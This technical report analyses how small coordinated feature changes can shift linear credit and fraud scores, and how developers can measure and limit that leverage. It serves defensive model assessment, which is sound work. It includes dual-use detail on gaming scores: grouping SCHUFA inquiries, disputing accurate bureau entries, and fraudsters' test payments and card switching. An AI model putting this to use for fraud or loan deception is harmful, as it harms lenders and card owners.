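# Small Feature Changes in Linear Fraud and Credit Scores: How They Add Up and How to Limit Them

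## Linear scores and the adversary's problem

A linear score is a weighted sum of facts about a person or a transaction, plus a constant. Lenders use such scores to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and fraud teams use them to decide which payments to stop or pass to an investigator. The facts in the sum are called features, and examples are monthly income, the number of late payments, and the hour of a card payment. Each feature has a fixed weight, which is how much the score changes when that feature rises by one unit.

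A linear score adds up the weighted features, so someone who changes several of them slightly, each in the direction that helps, can shift the total a good deal without making any single change that a reviewer would notice. The size of the shift depends on the weights and on which features that person can change.

### Reading a score

With features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the score s is

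s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In credit, the weights usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that fits them to past cases with known outcomes. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes it as the industry's preferred technique. The resulting score is the log-odds of the outcome. If eight borrowers repay for every one who defaults, the odds of repayment are 8 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. A score of zero means an even chance, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts any score *s* into a probability. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each one-unit rise in a feature with a weight of 0.5 multiplies them by e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, if the other features stay the same.

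Raw features come in euros, months and counts, which makes their weights hard to compare. Analysts therefore standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies across ordinary cases. If monthly income has a standard deviation of 1,000 euros, a rise of 200 euros is 0.2 standard deviations. A weight is then the change in the score when its feature rises by one standard deviation. Feature changes in this report are in standard deviations unless another unit is given.

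Lenders generally convert log-odds to points before reporting a score, usually by fixing how many points double the odds. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) builds two scorecards on which 20 points double the odds of repayment, with an offset of 600. One unit of log-odds is then worth 20/ln 2, or about 29 points. If 600 means even odds, 660 means 8 to 1 and 700 means 32 to 1.

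Scorecard developers usually divide each feature into bins and replace the raw value with the bin's "weight of evidence", which is how far the log-odds of repayment in that bin lie above or below the average for all borrowers. In Poretschkin's data, 4.38% of borrowers with a monthly income of 9,900 or more defaulted, which gives that bin a value of 0.45. The bin from 2,692 to 4,000 had a default rate of 9.12% and a value of −0.34. The score is linear in these values but moves in steps as the raw income changes, which matters to anyone trying to game it. On a sample scorecard in the same paper, raising a stated income from 6,900 to 7,100 adds three points, and raising it further to 9,900 adds nothing. A first payment 30 to 59 days late lowers the score by 21 points, more than twice the nine-point difference between the lowest and highest incomes.

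To turn a score into a decision, the lender sets a threshold and treats cases on either side differently. A case's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. The adversary tries to raise a credit score, where high usually means a safe borrower, and lower a fraud score, where high usually means a suspicious payment, but the arithmetic is the same in both settings.

The standard measure of how well a score ranks people is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Poretschkin's two scorecards, both drawn from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, reached 0.852 with automated binning and feature selection and 0.850 with manual work. When defaults are rare, a score can have a high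 AUC and still perform poorly on defaulters. Developers also normally compute AUC on cases that nobody has tampered with, so it does not show how well the ranking would hold up once applicants start adjusting their answers.

### Where linear scores are in use

Poretschkin calls classical scorecards "widely deployed" and accepted by regulators, particularly in retail lending and consumer finance. In Germany, the credit bureau SCHUFA now publishes a score that covers most adults. It runs from 100 to 999 and is based on twelve criteria, whose points anyone can add up. It is intended for banks, phone companies and retailers. According to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), the bureau holds data on more than 68 million people, and the new score will replace six older industry scores by the end of 2028. SCHUFA lists both logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, a method that combines many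 small decision trees, among its techniques, but doesn't state which it used to set the new points. This hardly matters to an applicant who has the points table, since the points add either way.

Linear scores seem to be less common in fraud detection than in credit scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) summarises workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. Those banks used decision-tree models for both credit and fraud, and neural networks mainly for fraud. The accompanying slides, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2025), list gradient boosting as a typical fraud detection technique and describe AI credit models as mostly running alongside older tools. This is weak evidence about linear models, because the supervisors chose banks that already reported using AI and relied on the banks' own accounts. They warn against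 generalising and note that it remains unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, so an unknown number of banks may run linear fraud scores without reporting them.

Finished scorecards are short. SCHUFA's has twelve criteria, and a research scorecard in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) has five. According to Poretschkin, developers often start with hundreds of candidate variables and drop those with unreliable data, legal problems, little predictive value or too much overlap with the rest. It is unclear how much SCHUFA cut. Hesse puts the earlier number at around 100 criteria, while BBVA's customer guide, *The new SCHUFA score*, gives a figure of about 250 data points. The figures may measure different things. Besides the short public score, SCHUFA sells a separate mortgage score and lets some large clients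 draw on a pool of 40 criteria.

Fraud models tend to use more inputs, though banks rarely publish the number. Public datasets give a rough idea. The card-payment data that researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles released has 30 inputs, and the data that the payments company Vesta supplied for a 2019 competition has more than 400 columns.

### Evasion with two features

Evasion means changing a model's inputs at decision time without changing the model. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) study evasion in peer-to-peer lending, where applicants supply many of the figures and can alter them. Poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from, is a separate problem and is not covered here.

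The adversary is a fraudster or an applicant who changes inputs to get a better score without changing the true risk. In practice, the line between manipulating a score and reducing the risk is blurry. Paying off a credit card improves the input and probably reduces the risk, but moving the balance to a lender that doesn't report to any bureau improves only the input.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data. It opens with the example of a fraud model that lets a payment through once the amount goes from 100 to 101 euros. In a linear score without bins, one extra euro shifts the score by the weight per euro, so it can only do this to a payment that was already very close to the threshold. Small changes to several features are a bigger concern because their effects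 on the score can add up.

Suppose a score for the log-odds of repayment uses two standardised features: stated income, with a weight of 0.5, and card utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use), with a weight of −0.4. An applicant falls 0.15 short of the threshold. Overstating income by 0.2 standard deviations adds 0.10 to the score, and lowering utilisation by the same amount adds 0.08. Neither change is enough alone, but together they add 0.18 and the applicant passes. That is a gain of about five points on a scale where 20 points double the odds. Because the weights have opposite signs, raising both features by 0.2 would have added only 0.02.

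The scorecard published in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* shows the same effect with real points. Points count risk, and the lender flags any borrower with 10 or more. Utilisation, rounded to one decimal place, adds ten times its value, and having eight or more open credit lines and loans adds one point. A borrower who has used the whole credit limit, has eight open accounts and scores zero on the other three predictors has 11 points. Either lowering utilisation to 90% or paying off one small loan early leaves the borrower flagged with 10 points, but doing both lowers the score to 9 and removes the flag.

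SCHUFA's steps are larger. A person with no inquiries or transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past twelve months gets 117 points, compared with 82 for one, 44 for two and 0 for three or more. Several within 28 days count as one, so an applicant who groups them keeps points that a less informed applicant would lose. Inquiries from outside banking are worth up to 99 more points. Applicants can do little to change other criteria. For example, SCHUFA gives the full 94 points for the current address only after twenty years there.

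*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026) collects complaints from German consumer advice centres, in which some consumers report feeling forced to weigh a change of provider or a new contract against its effect on their score. Because vzbv selected striking cases, they don't show how common this is. These consumers are hardly fraudsters, but they are responding to the same incentives that an adversary would exploit on purpose.

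### How much room the adversary has

In the example with income and utilisation, the applicant's budget was a limit of 0.2 standard deviations on the change to each feature. Other budgets cap the number of features that an adversary can change, or the money and effort that the changes require. A change is feasible if it is within the budget and the facts of the application allow it. For example, an applicant cannot alter a date of birth that the bank has on file, whatever the budget. Leverage is the largest shift in the score that a feasible change can produce, here 0.18. Evasion works when leverage is at least as large as the margin, here 0.15.

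Leverage depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight would double both the adversary's shift and the differences between honest applicants' scores. Dividing leverage by the standard deviation of the score across ordinary cases gives relative leverage, which allows a fairer comparison between two models.

Features also tend to move together. Correlation measures how closely two features do this across ordinary cases. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose a lender records income from both a payslip and a tax return, and the two figures nearly always agree. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then give honest applicants almost the same scores as weights of 3 and −2, because both pairs sum to 1. But an applicant who can move each figure separately by 0.2 standard deviations can gain 0.2 under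 the first pair and 1.0 under the second. Developers already screen for such overlap, mostly to keep their estimates stable. Poretschkin's automated procedure, for example, drops a feature when the others explain more than 90% of its variation.

Published studies disagree on whether using fewer features, or less correlated ones, makes a score harder to manipulate. Much of the disagreement comes from how they limit the adversary. Some assume an applicant who can change every answer slightly, while others assume one who can forge a single document. SCHUFA's new score shows why fewer features could help or hurt. With twelve criteria instead of a hundred, an applicant has fewer things to adjust, but each criterion can account for a larger share of the total, and anyone can look up how much it counts.

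## Describing what the adversary can change

Leverage depends on which changes are feasible, so whoever builds or checks a score needs to write those down before calculating anything. A table with one row per feature is enough. Each row should record whether the adversary can change the feature, in which direction and how far, how much money or effort the change takes, who verifies the value, and which other features change with it.

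A feature is manipulable if the adversary can change it directly or through some action, and fixed otherwise. A date of birth on file, for example, is fixed. Card utilisation is manipulable even though applicants don't usually enter it on the loan form themselves, because anyone with some cash can lower it by repaying part of the balance before applying.

Many features can move in only one direction. An account can get older but not younger, and a fraudster can add payments to a stolen card's history but cannot delete any. If δ is the change in a feature, the row should give limits of the form −a ≤ δ ≤ b, and the change is one-sided when either a or b is zero. A one-sided change helps the adversary only if the allowed direction improves the score, so adding payments doesn't help a fraudster if frequent payments make the score worse.

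The limits also vary from case to case. Suppose card utilisation has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A borrower at 45% can lower it by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but a borrower at 6% can lower it by only 0.2.

It is better to fill in the table without looking at the weights, because they can change when developers refit the model. A feature with a small weight today may have a large one next year, while the facts about who checks a payslip stay much the same.

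### A loan application

The entries here are illustrative. A lender would replace the words with figures wherever it has them.

| Feature | Can the applicant change it? | Direction and range | Cost | Who verifies it | What moves with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Yes, on the form | Up, until it looks implausible for the job | Almost nothing if nobody checks; otherwise a forged payslip and the risk of prosecution | The lender, from payslips, tax returns or bank statements | Debt-to-income ratio, disposable income |
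| Card utilisation | Yes, by repaying, moving the balance or getting a higher limit | Down, at most to zero | Cash, a transfer fee or nothing | The card issuer, through its reports to the bureau | Total debt; a new card also adds an inquiry |
| Age of oldest account | Rarely | Up, normally by one month per month | Waiting | The bureau | Average account age |
| Bureau record | In part, by disputing entries | Fewer negative entries | Time, or a credit repair firm's fee | The bureau and the company that reported the entry | Late-payment counts, time since the last late payment, bureau score |

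Stated income is the easiest of the four to falsify and probably the one that lenders check most. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, argue that such checks push a dishonest applicant towards features that nobody checks closely. They built an attack that penalises changes to a feature more heavily the more likely an expert is to check it, and tested it on neural networks using four public credit datasets. It changed the decision in almost 95% of cases, with a low of 86% on one dataset. Its changes were 1.7 times as large overall as those of a standard attack that ignores checking, but they fell less on the features an expert would check.

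This supports having a column for verification, though the numbers are less useful. Ballet and colleagues assumed that experts check a feature in proportion to its correlation with the outcome, without observing any loan officers. They also let the attack move every numeric feature anywhere within the range found in the data, whether or not a real applicant could make that change.

The cost column should also include the consequences of being caught. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) now governs consumer credit in the EU. According to Lawplayer's reproduction of Article 18, a lender may not cancel a loan, or change it to the borrower's detriment, because the lender assessed the borrower incorrectly. A borrower who knowingly falsified or withheld information loses that protection.

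An applicant can work on their credit bureau record before applying, even though the lender fetches it directly and the application form locks it. Marking such a feature as fixed because the form locks it is a common error. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, US lenders that refuse someone because of a credit report must notify them of their right to a free copy and their right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. Most people who dispute an entry presumably have a real mistake to fix, but others dispute correct entries in the hope of getting them removed. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and that it blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. Those totals are a reason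 to treat the record as manipulable, but they can't be used to estimate how much applicants can change it, because they don't show how many entries the bureaus removed or how many of those were accurate.

Applicants can sometimes change even the recorded age of their oldest account. In the United States, a relative can add an applicant as an authorised user on an old card, and the card's history may then appear on the applicant's record. A developer who wrote "fixed" in the row for this feature would set its limits to zero and understate the leverage.

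### A card payment

For a fraudster with a stolen card, the table looks different.

| Feature | Can the fraudster change it? | Direction and range | Cost | Who verifies it | What moves with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | Either way, above zero and within the card's limit | Smaller takings if lower, more risk of a block if higher | The issuer sees the exact amount | Hourly and daily totals, averages, ratio to the usual payment |
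| Time | Yes | Mostly later | The owner may cancel the card in the meantime | The payment network's clock | Hour of day, time since the last payment, recent counts and totals |
| Merchant type | Yes, by buying elsewhere | Any type that takes the card | Goods that are harder to resell | The merchant's bank, which assigns the category | The merchant's fraud rate and typical amount |
| Device | Yes, by switching or disguising it | Any device | Low | Device checks, which are fallible | Age of the device, number of cards seen on it, apparent location |
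| Spending averages | Only through payments, or by using another card | Slowly on one card, at once with another | Extra payments, or the price of another stolen card | The issuer, which calculates them | The other averages for the same card |

Verification matters less for card payments than for loans. A payslip can disprove an overstated income, but a fraudster who lowers the amount really does make a smaller payment, so the issuer's figure is correct even though the fraudster has changed the input. The fraudster is held back because smaller payments bring in less money. A payment of two euros may pass every check but yields very little.

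Features based on an account's history are harder to change. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that fraud models usually work on features that combine many transactions and depend on the account's past use, which limits what an attacker can do. The spending averages on a stolen card reflect months of the owner's purchases, and one new payment barely changes them. Treating them as fixed would still be wrong, because a fraudster with several stolen cards can choose the one whose history suits the planned purchase.

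### One action, many features

Derived features are those the lender or issuer calculates from other inputs. If an applicant earns 2,000 euros a month and pays 800 on existing debts, the debt-to-income ratio is 40% and disposable income is 1,200. Falsely stating an income of 2,500 changes three features, because it raises the income feature itself, lowers the ratio to 32% and raises disposable income to 1,700.

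Fraud models rely heavily on derived features. For example, a fraud score might have three features that depend on the amount of a payment. Their weights, given per raw unit instead of per standard deviation, are 0.002 per euro for the amount, 0.001 per euro for the card's total over the last hour, and 0.3 for the ratio of the amount to the card's usual payment of 50 euros. If a fraudster cuts a payment from 100 euros to 50, the hourly total falls from 1,200 to 1,150 euros and the ratio falls from 2 to 1. The score then falls by 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.45.

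In general, if a raw input changes from r to r′ and each derived feature xᵢ equals fᵢ(r), the score changes by

Δs = Σ wᵢ [fᵢ(r′) − fᵢ(r)],

where the sum covers every feature that depends on r. A score that is linear in its features needn't be linear in the raw inputs. Waiting one more minute can push an earlier payment out of a 24-hour window, and the count for that window then drops by one all at once.

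Another common error is to treat derived features as independent, which can make the leverage estimate too low or too high. An analyst who assumes that the fraudster can change only one of the three features would count a fall of 0.30 and miss the other 0.15. An analyst who gives each feature its own range might allow an hourly total of zero alongside a payment of 100 euros, which is impossible because the total includes the payment. If the weight on the hourly total were negative, say −0.001, cutting the payment would lower the score by only 0.35, because the smaller total would partly offset the fall. The last column of the table is meant to catch such links between features. Because one action can change several features, a budget that counts changes should count actions rather than features.

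In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) let a simulated fraudster change only the raw inputs and then recalculated the features derived from them. Their example is a count of a card's payments in the last 24 hours. Raising that count directly from 5 to 12 would mean shifting the times of several other payments, and each shift would alter other counts and totals.

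Melo and colleagues' procedure has four steps. It changes simple inputs such as location, changes the payment's time and updates the features that depend on it, does the same for the amount, and finally resets the card's history if the fraudster has switched cards. Some updates are exact, such as subtracting 50 euros from a total. Updates after a change of time are harder, because different payments may then fall within each feature's time window. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop in a month, they look up the average value of the feature at the new hour. For small groups, they train a regression model to predict the new value. They dropped the features that these models predicted badly, and the fraud model performed about as well without them.

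Each action also has a cost. After interviewing fraud experts, Melo and colleagues set costs on a scale where making every change to the maximum adds up to 100:

| Action | Cost | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise the network | 3 | Another value from the data |
| Change the apparent location | 4 | Regions with enough payments in the data |
| Move the time | Up to 18 | Less than one week either way |
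| Change the amount | Up to 26 | 2% to five times the original |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 | Card history resets |
| Completely different card | 49 | Card history resets and all card details change |

A fraudster with a budget of 30 can therefore change the amount and the location as far as the ranges allow, but a new card would exceed the budget. Melo and colleagues call the figures illustrative, and another company would need its own.

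Melo and colleagues tested the method on about 34 million online card payments from a payment processing network, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Before any attack, the model, a set of boosted decision trees with around 250 engineered features, caught 58% of the fraud while flagging 1% of legitimate payments. Random search, with 500 iterations for each payment, got between 20% and 80% of the attacked payments past the model, depending on the budget. Changing the card was especially effective. They then used adversarial training, which fits the model to payments altered in this way. It prevented performance losses of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original model did no better than guessing, while the retrained models remained effective. On unaltered payments, the retrained models performed 4% to 7% worse than the original.

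These percentages don't apply to linear scores, because they come from a tree-based model whose exact output the simulated fraudster could see. The same recalculation can be used with a linear score, since it happens before the data enters any model. The last step is then easier, because the developer only has to multiply the recalculated changes by the weights and add the results.

### What the adversary knows

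Being able to change a feature is of limited use to an adversary who doesn't know that it affects the score. Lunghi and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the adversary knows the model's structure and weights, from black-box attacks, where the adversary can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Many real cases fall in between. Anyone can look up the points in SCHUFA's new score, while card issuers normally keep their fraud weights secret.

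Keeping a linear score secret gives it limited protection. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an adversary who sees only whether a classifier accepts or rejects each input. It proves that if the classifier is linear and its features are continuous, the adversary can find an input that passes with a total weighted change from its preferred input as close as desired to the minimum. The number of queries needed grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

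The theorem assumes that the adversary knows what the features are, can submit any combination of values, and starts with one accepted and one rejected example. The cost must be a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes. The classifier must give consistent answers and stay the same throughout. Lowd and Meek leave noisy or frequently retrained classifiers as open questions.

Features that are either present or absent make the problem harder. Deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. But the adversary doesn't need to know this to find an input that passes. If every change is equally hard to make, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find one that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

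Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 emails. More than half the time, the disguised message needed at most 17% more change than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the simulated spammer could not begin the attack, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other. The typical number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use.

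No one can submit 9,000 loan applications, and even a few inquiries lower a score like SCHUFA's. But a scorecard with twelve features should need far fewer queries than a filter with a thousand words to try, and online quotes that leave no trace on the record would let applicants experiment without lowering their score. Fraudsters can experiment more than loan applicants can. Lunghi and colleagues describe how fraudsters could compromise several cards and make test payments to learn what the system accepts, losing some of the cards along the way. Derived features make this harder because the fraudster cannot submit arbitrary combinations of them.

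How much the adversary needs to know also depends on the budget. Someone who can move every feature a little needs only the sign of each weight, and in credit scoring most signs are obvious, such as that higher income helps an applicant and late payments hurt. Someone who can forge only one document needs to know which feature changes the score most for the effort, so hiding the weights hinders them more. For a safety check, it makes sense to assume that the adversary knows all the weights and to treat secrecy as extra protection.

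### What a refusal reveals

Lenders must also disclose some of this information. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, either straight away or on request. The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, states that the lender must disclose the principal reasons, which must be factors the system actually scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

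One accepted way to choose the reasons is to take the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who just passed. In a linear score, the shortfall on feature i is wᵢ(mᵢ − xᵢ), where mᵢ is that average and xᵢ is the applicant's value. Suppose income has a weight of 0.5 and card utilisation a weight of −0.4, as in the earlier example. An applicant whose income is 0.2 standard deviations below the average and whose utilisation is one standard deviation above it loses 0.10 on income and 0.40 on utilisation, so utilisation is the stronger reason despite its smaller weight. The notice therefore identifies features that affect the score and on which this applicant has room to improve, though it doesn't disclose the weights.

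If the lender used a credit score from a bureau, the applicant also receives that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the regulator withdrew its 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms on May 12, 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a 2023 circular on refusal notices among the same withdrawals. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the regulation. The latest amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. The three main changes that Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not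 refusal notices.

EU law requires a fuller explanation of how the data were used. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in favor of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit assessment. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision came about. According to the standard quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the person must be able to understand which personal data the company used "and how they have been used". Neither handing over the algorithm nor listing every step of the calculation meets this standard. The 2023 directive adds a right to request a clear explanation from the lender when a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Its rules have applied since November 20, 2026, although Radar Digital's *BNPL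 in the EU* notes that implementation still differs between countries.

An explanation that meets the European standard could well reveal whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, which an American notice can leave out. Neither system requires the lender to publish its weights. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A refused applicant would then have the first column of the feature table, along with their own values.

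## Computing the largest shift in the score

Once the feature table is complete, leverage takes only a short calculation. Let d₁ to dₙ be the changes to the n features. Before the changes the score is b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, and afterwards it is b + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + dᵢ). The difference is

w·d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

The constant and the original inputs have dropped out. Leverage is the largest value of this sum:

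L = max w·d, over all feasible changes d.

An applicant's original inputs therefore affect the largest shift only if they limit which changes are feasible, as when card utilisation is already close to zero. The formula assumes that the adversary wants a higher score. For a fraud score, which the adversary wants to lower, the formula applies once the sign of every weight is reversed.

The examples below use an invented score for the log-odds of repayment. It has five standardised features, A to E, with weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2.

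### Four simple budgets

Suppose the adversary can move every feature by up to e in either direction. Each term wᵢdᵢ is then at most e|wᵢ|, which the adversary reaches by moving the feature by e in the direction that helps. Moving one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move, so the largest shift in the score is e times the sum of the absolute weights.

A budget can instead limit the Euclidean length of the change, √(d₁² + … + dₙ²), to r. Large changes to a single feature use up this budget quickly because the formula squares them. The adversary shifts the score most by moving each feature in proportion to its weight. The shift is then r times the Euclidean norm of the weights, √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). With r = 0.5, the adversary moves A by 0.36, B by 0.27, C by 0.18, and D and E by 0.09 each.

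If the budget limits total movement, |d₁| + … + |dₙ|, to t, the adversary shifts the score most by putting all the movement into the feature with the largest absolute weight. The leverage is then t times that absolute weight. If the adversary can instead change any k features by up to one unit each, the best choice is the k features with the largest absolute weights, and the leverage is the sum of those absolute weights.

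| Budget | Leverage | Size in the example | All five features | A and B fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature by up to e | e × sum of absolute weights | e = 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Euclidean length up to r | r × Euclidean norm of the weights | r = 0.5 | 0.557 | 0.245 |
| Total movement up to t | t × largest absolute weight | t = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Any k features by up to one unit | Sum of the k largest absolute weights | k = 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

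A shift of 0.55 in the log-odds lowers an applicant's default probability from 0.30 to 0.198, or from 0.05 to 0.029. On a scale where 20 points double the odds, the shift is about 16 points in both cases. Because the change in probability depends on the starting probability, leverage is better reported in log-odds or points.

The budgets in the table allow different amounts of movement. Moving all five features by 0.25 gives a Euclidean length of 0.56 and a total movement of 1.25, while moving two features by a full unit gives a total movement of 2. The figure of 1.4 therefore doesn't show that changing two features is generally more dangerous than changing all of them slightly. Holding A and B fixed reduces the leverage by 50% to 64%, depending on the budget. The reduction is smallest for the total movement budget, because the adversary can put all the movement into C.

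Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the formula for changes of equal size to every feature and noted that it is exact for logistic regression. When they applied it to a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, moving each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The images have hundreds of pixels, so the model's sum has far more terms than a scorecard's.

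When the budget limits the number of features that can change, the largest shift is worth calculating for every limit k. If each feature can move by at most one unit, these shifts are the running totals of the sorted weights, which in the example are 0.8, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. An applicant who is 1.5 short of the threshold must therefore change at least three features. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a measure called weight evenness that condenses the running totals into one number. It is 0 when only one feature has a nonzero weight and 1 when all the weights are equal. In the example it is 0.64. Evenness is convenient for comparing models, but the running totals are more useful to someone who knows roughly how many documents an applicant could forge.

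### Dual norms

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The budget that lets every feature move by e uses the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute entry in the list. The other two norms in the table are Euclidean length and the sum of absolute entries. Every norm has a dual norm, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines in effect as the largest value of w·d for any d of size at most 1. If the budget is ε and the norm is the only restriction on the changes, it follows directly that

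L = ε × (dual norm of w).

The maximum norm and the sum of absolute entries are duals of each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. A limit on the largest change to any feature therefore makes the largest possible shift in the score proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, while a limit on the sum of the absolute changes makes it proportional to the largest absolute weight. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same pairs of norms to choose penalties for fitting weights, which a later section covers.

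The number of changed features is not a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double that number. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey of how to make decisions that withstand errors in the data, avoids this problem by limiting each feature's movement to one unit and total movement to k. The adversary could then move more than k features part of the way, but would gain nothing by it, so the leverage is still the sum of the k largest absolute weights. These limits do define a norm, whose dual is the largest absolute weight when k = 1 and the sum of all the absolute weights when k = n.

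*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) states that a linear decision can be changed exactly when the budget times the dual norm of the weights is at least as large as the margin. The smallest budget that works is therefore the margin divided by the dual norm. If the budget limits each feature separately, an applicant who is 0.33 short needs to move all five features by 0.33/2.2 = 0.15. If it limits total movement, the same applicant needs 0.33/0.8, or about 0.41, all of it in feature A.

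Vilucchio and colleagues also analyze the case where the changes must leave the true risk unchanged. Suppose that only A and B affect repayment, with true weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The adversary must then keep 0.8d_A + 0.6d_B at zero, so B's contribution to the score cancels A's. Only C, D and E can raise the score, and the leverage with every feature limited to 0.25 falls from 0.55 to 0.20. If the score's weights matched the true ones, the leverage would be zero, since anything that raised the score would also reduce the risk.

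This stricter calculation suits genuine changes, such as paying off a card. The ordinary formula applies to forged documents, because overstating income by any amount doesn't change the applicant's real income or risk. The stricter calculation also requires the true weights, which no lender knows.

### Changes that respect normal correlations

The Euclidean budget allows combinations that would look odd in practice, such as a much higher income on the payslip than on the tax return. An alternative is to measure a change by how unusual it would be given how the features normally vary together. Let S be the covariance matrix, a table holding the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. For standardised features, the covariances are simply the correlations. The budget is

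√(dᵀS⁻¹d) ≤ r,

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. Statisticians call the left-hand side the Mahalanobis distance. To find the leverage, write d = S^½u, where S^½ is the matrix that gives S when multiplied by itself. The budget then becomes an ordinary Euclidean limit on u, and the score shift becomes (S^½w)·u. The Euclidean formula gives

L = r × √(wᵀSw).

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) use this budget in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* to train neural networks for credit risk, malware and spam. They note that it equals the Euclidean budget if the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. In that case, with r = 0.5, the leverage in the example is again 0.557. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5 and the other features are uncorrelated, the leverage rises to 0.66, because it is then common for A and B to rise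 together. If the correlation is −0.5, it falls to 0.44.

This choice greatly changes the leverage for the two income figures from the first section. When the applicant could move each figure separately by 0.2, weights of 3 and −2 gave a leverage of 1.0. If the correlation between the figures is 0.99 and r is 0.2, the same weights give 0.21, almost the same as the 0.20 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Raising one figure by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 would need an r of about 2.8, since honest applicants almost never show such a gap. The budget is therefore appropriate if someone compares the payslip with the tax return, but otherwise it understates how far an applicant can shift the score.

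If S is the covariance matrix of ordinary cases, a developer also can't use this budget to compare how easily two scores can be manipulated. √(wᵀSw) is then the standard deviation of the score across those cases, so the relative leverage is exactly r whatever the weights.

If some features can't change, the calculation must replace S with the covariance of the other features when the fixed ones are held constant. For example, if only one feature is fixed and another has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the other feature's standard deviation falls to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its usual value.

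It is also hard to choose r. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, treats an altered case as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds the square root of a chi-squared critical value. With five features and a 5% significance level, the limit is about 3.33. This would be a very loose budget for changes, since with uncorrelated features it gives a leverage of 3.7 in the example, enough to lower a default probability from 0.30 to about 0.01. Lenders would do better to base r on the ranges in the feature table, because a cutoff for spotting unusual people is a poor guide to how much one person's features can change.

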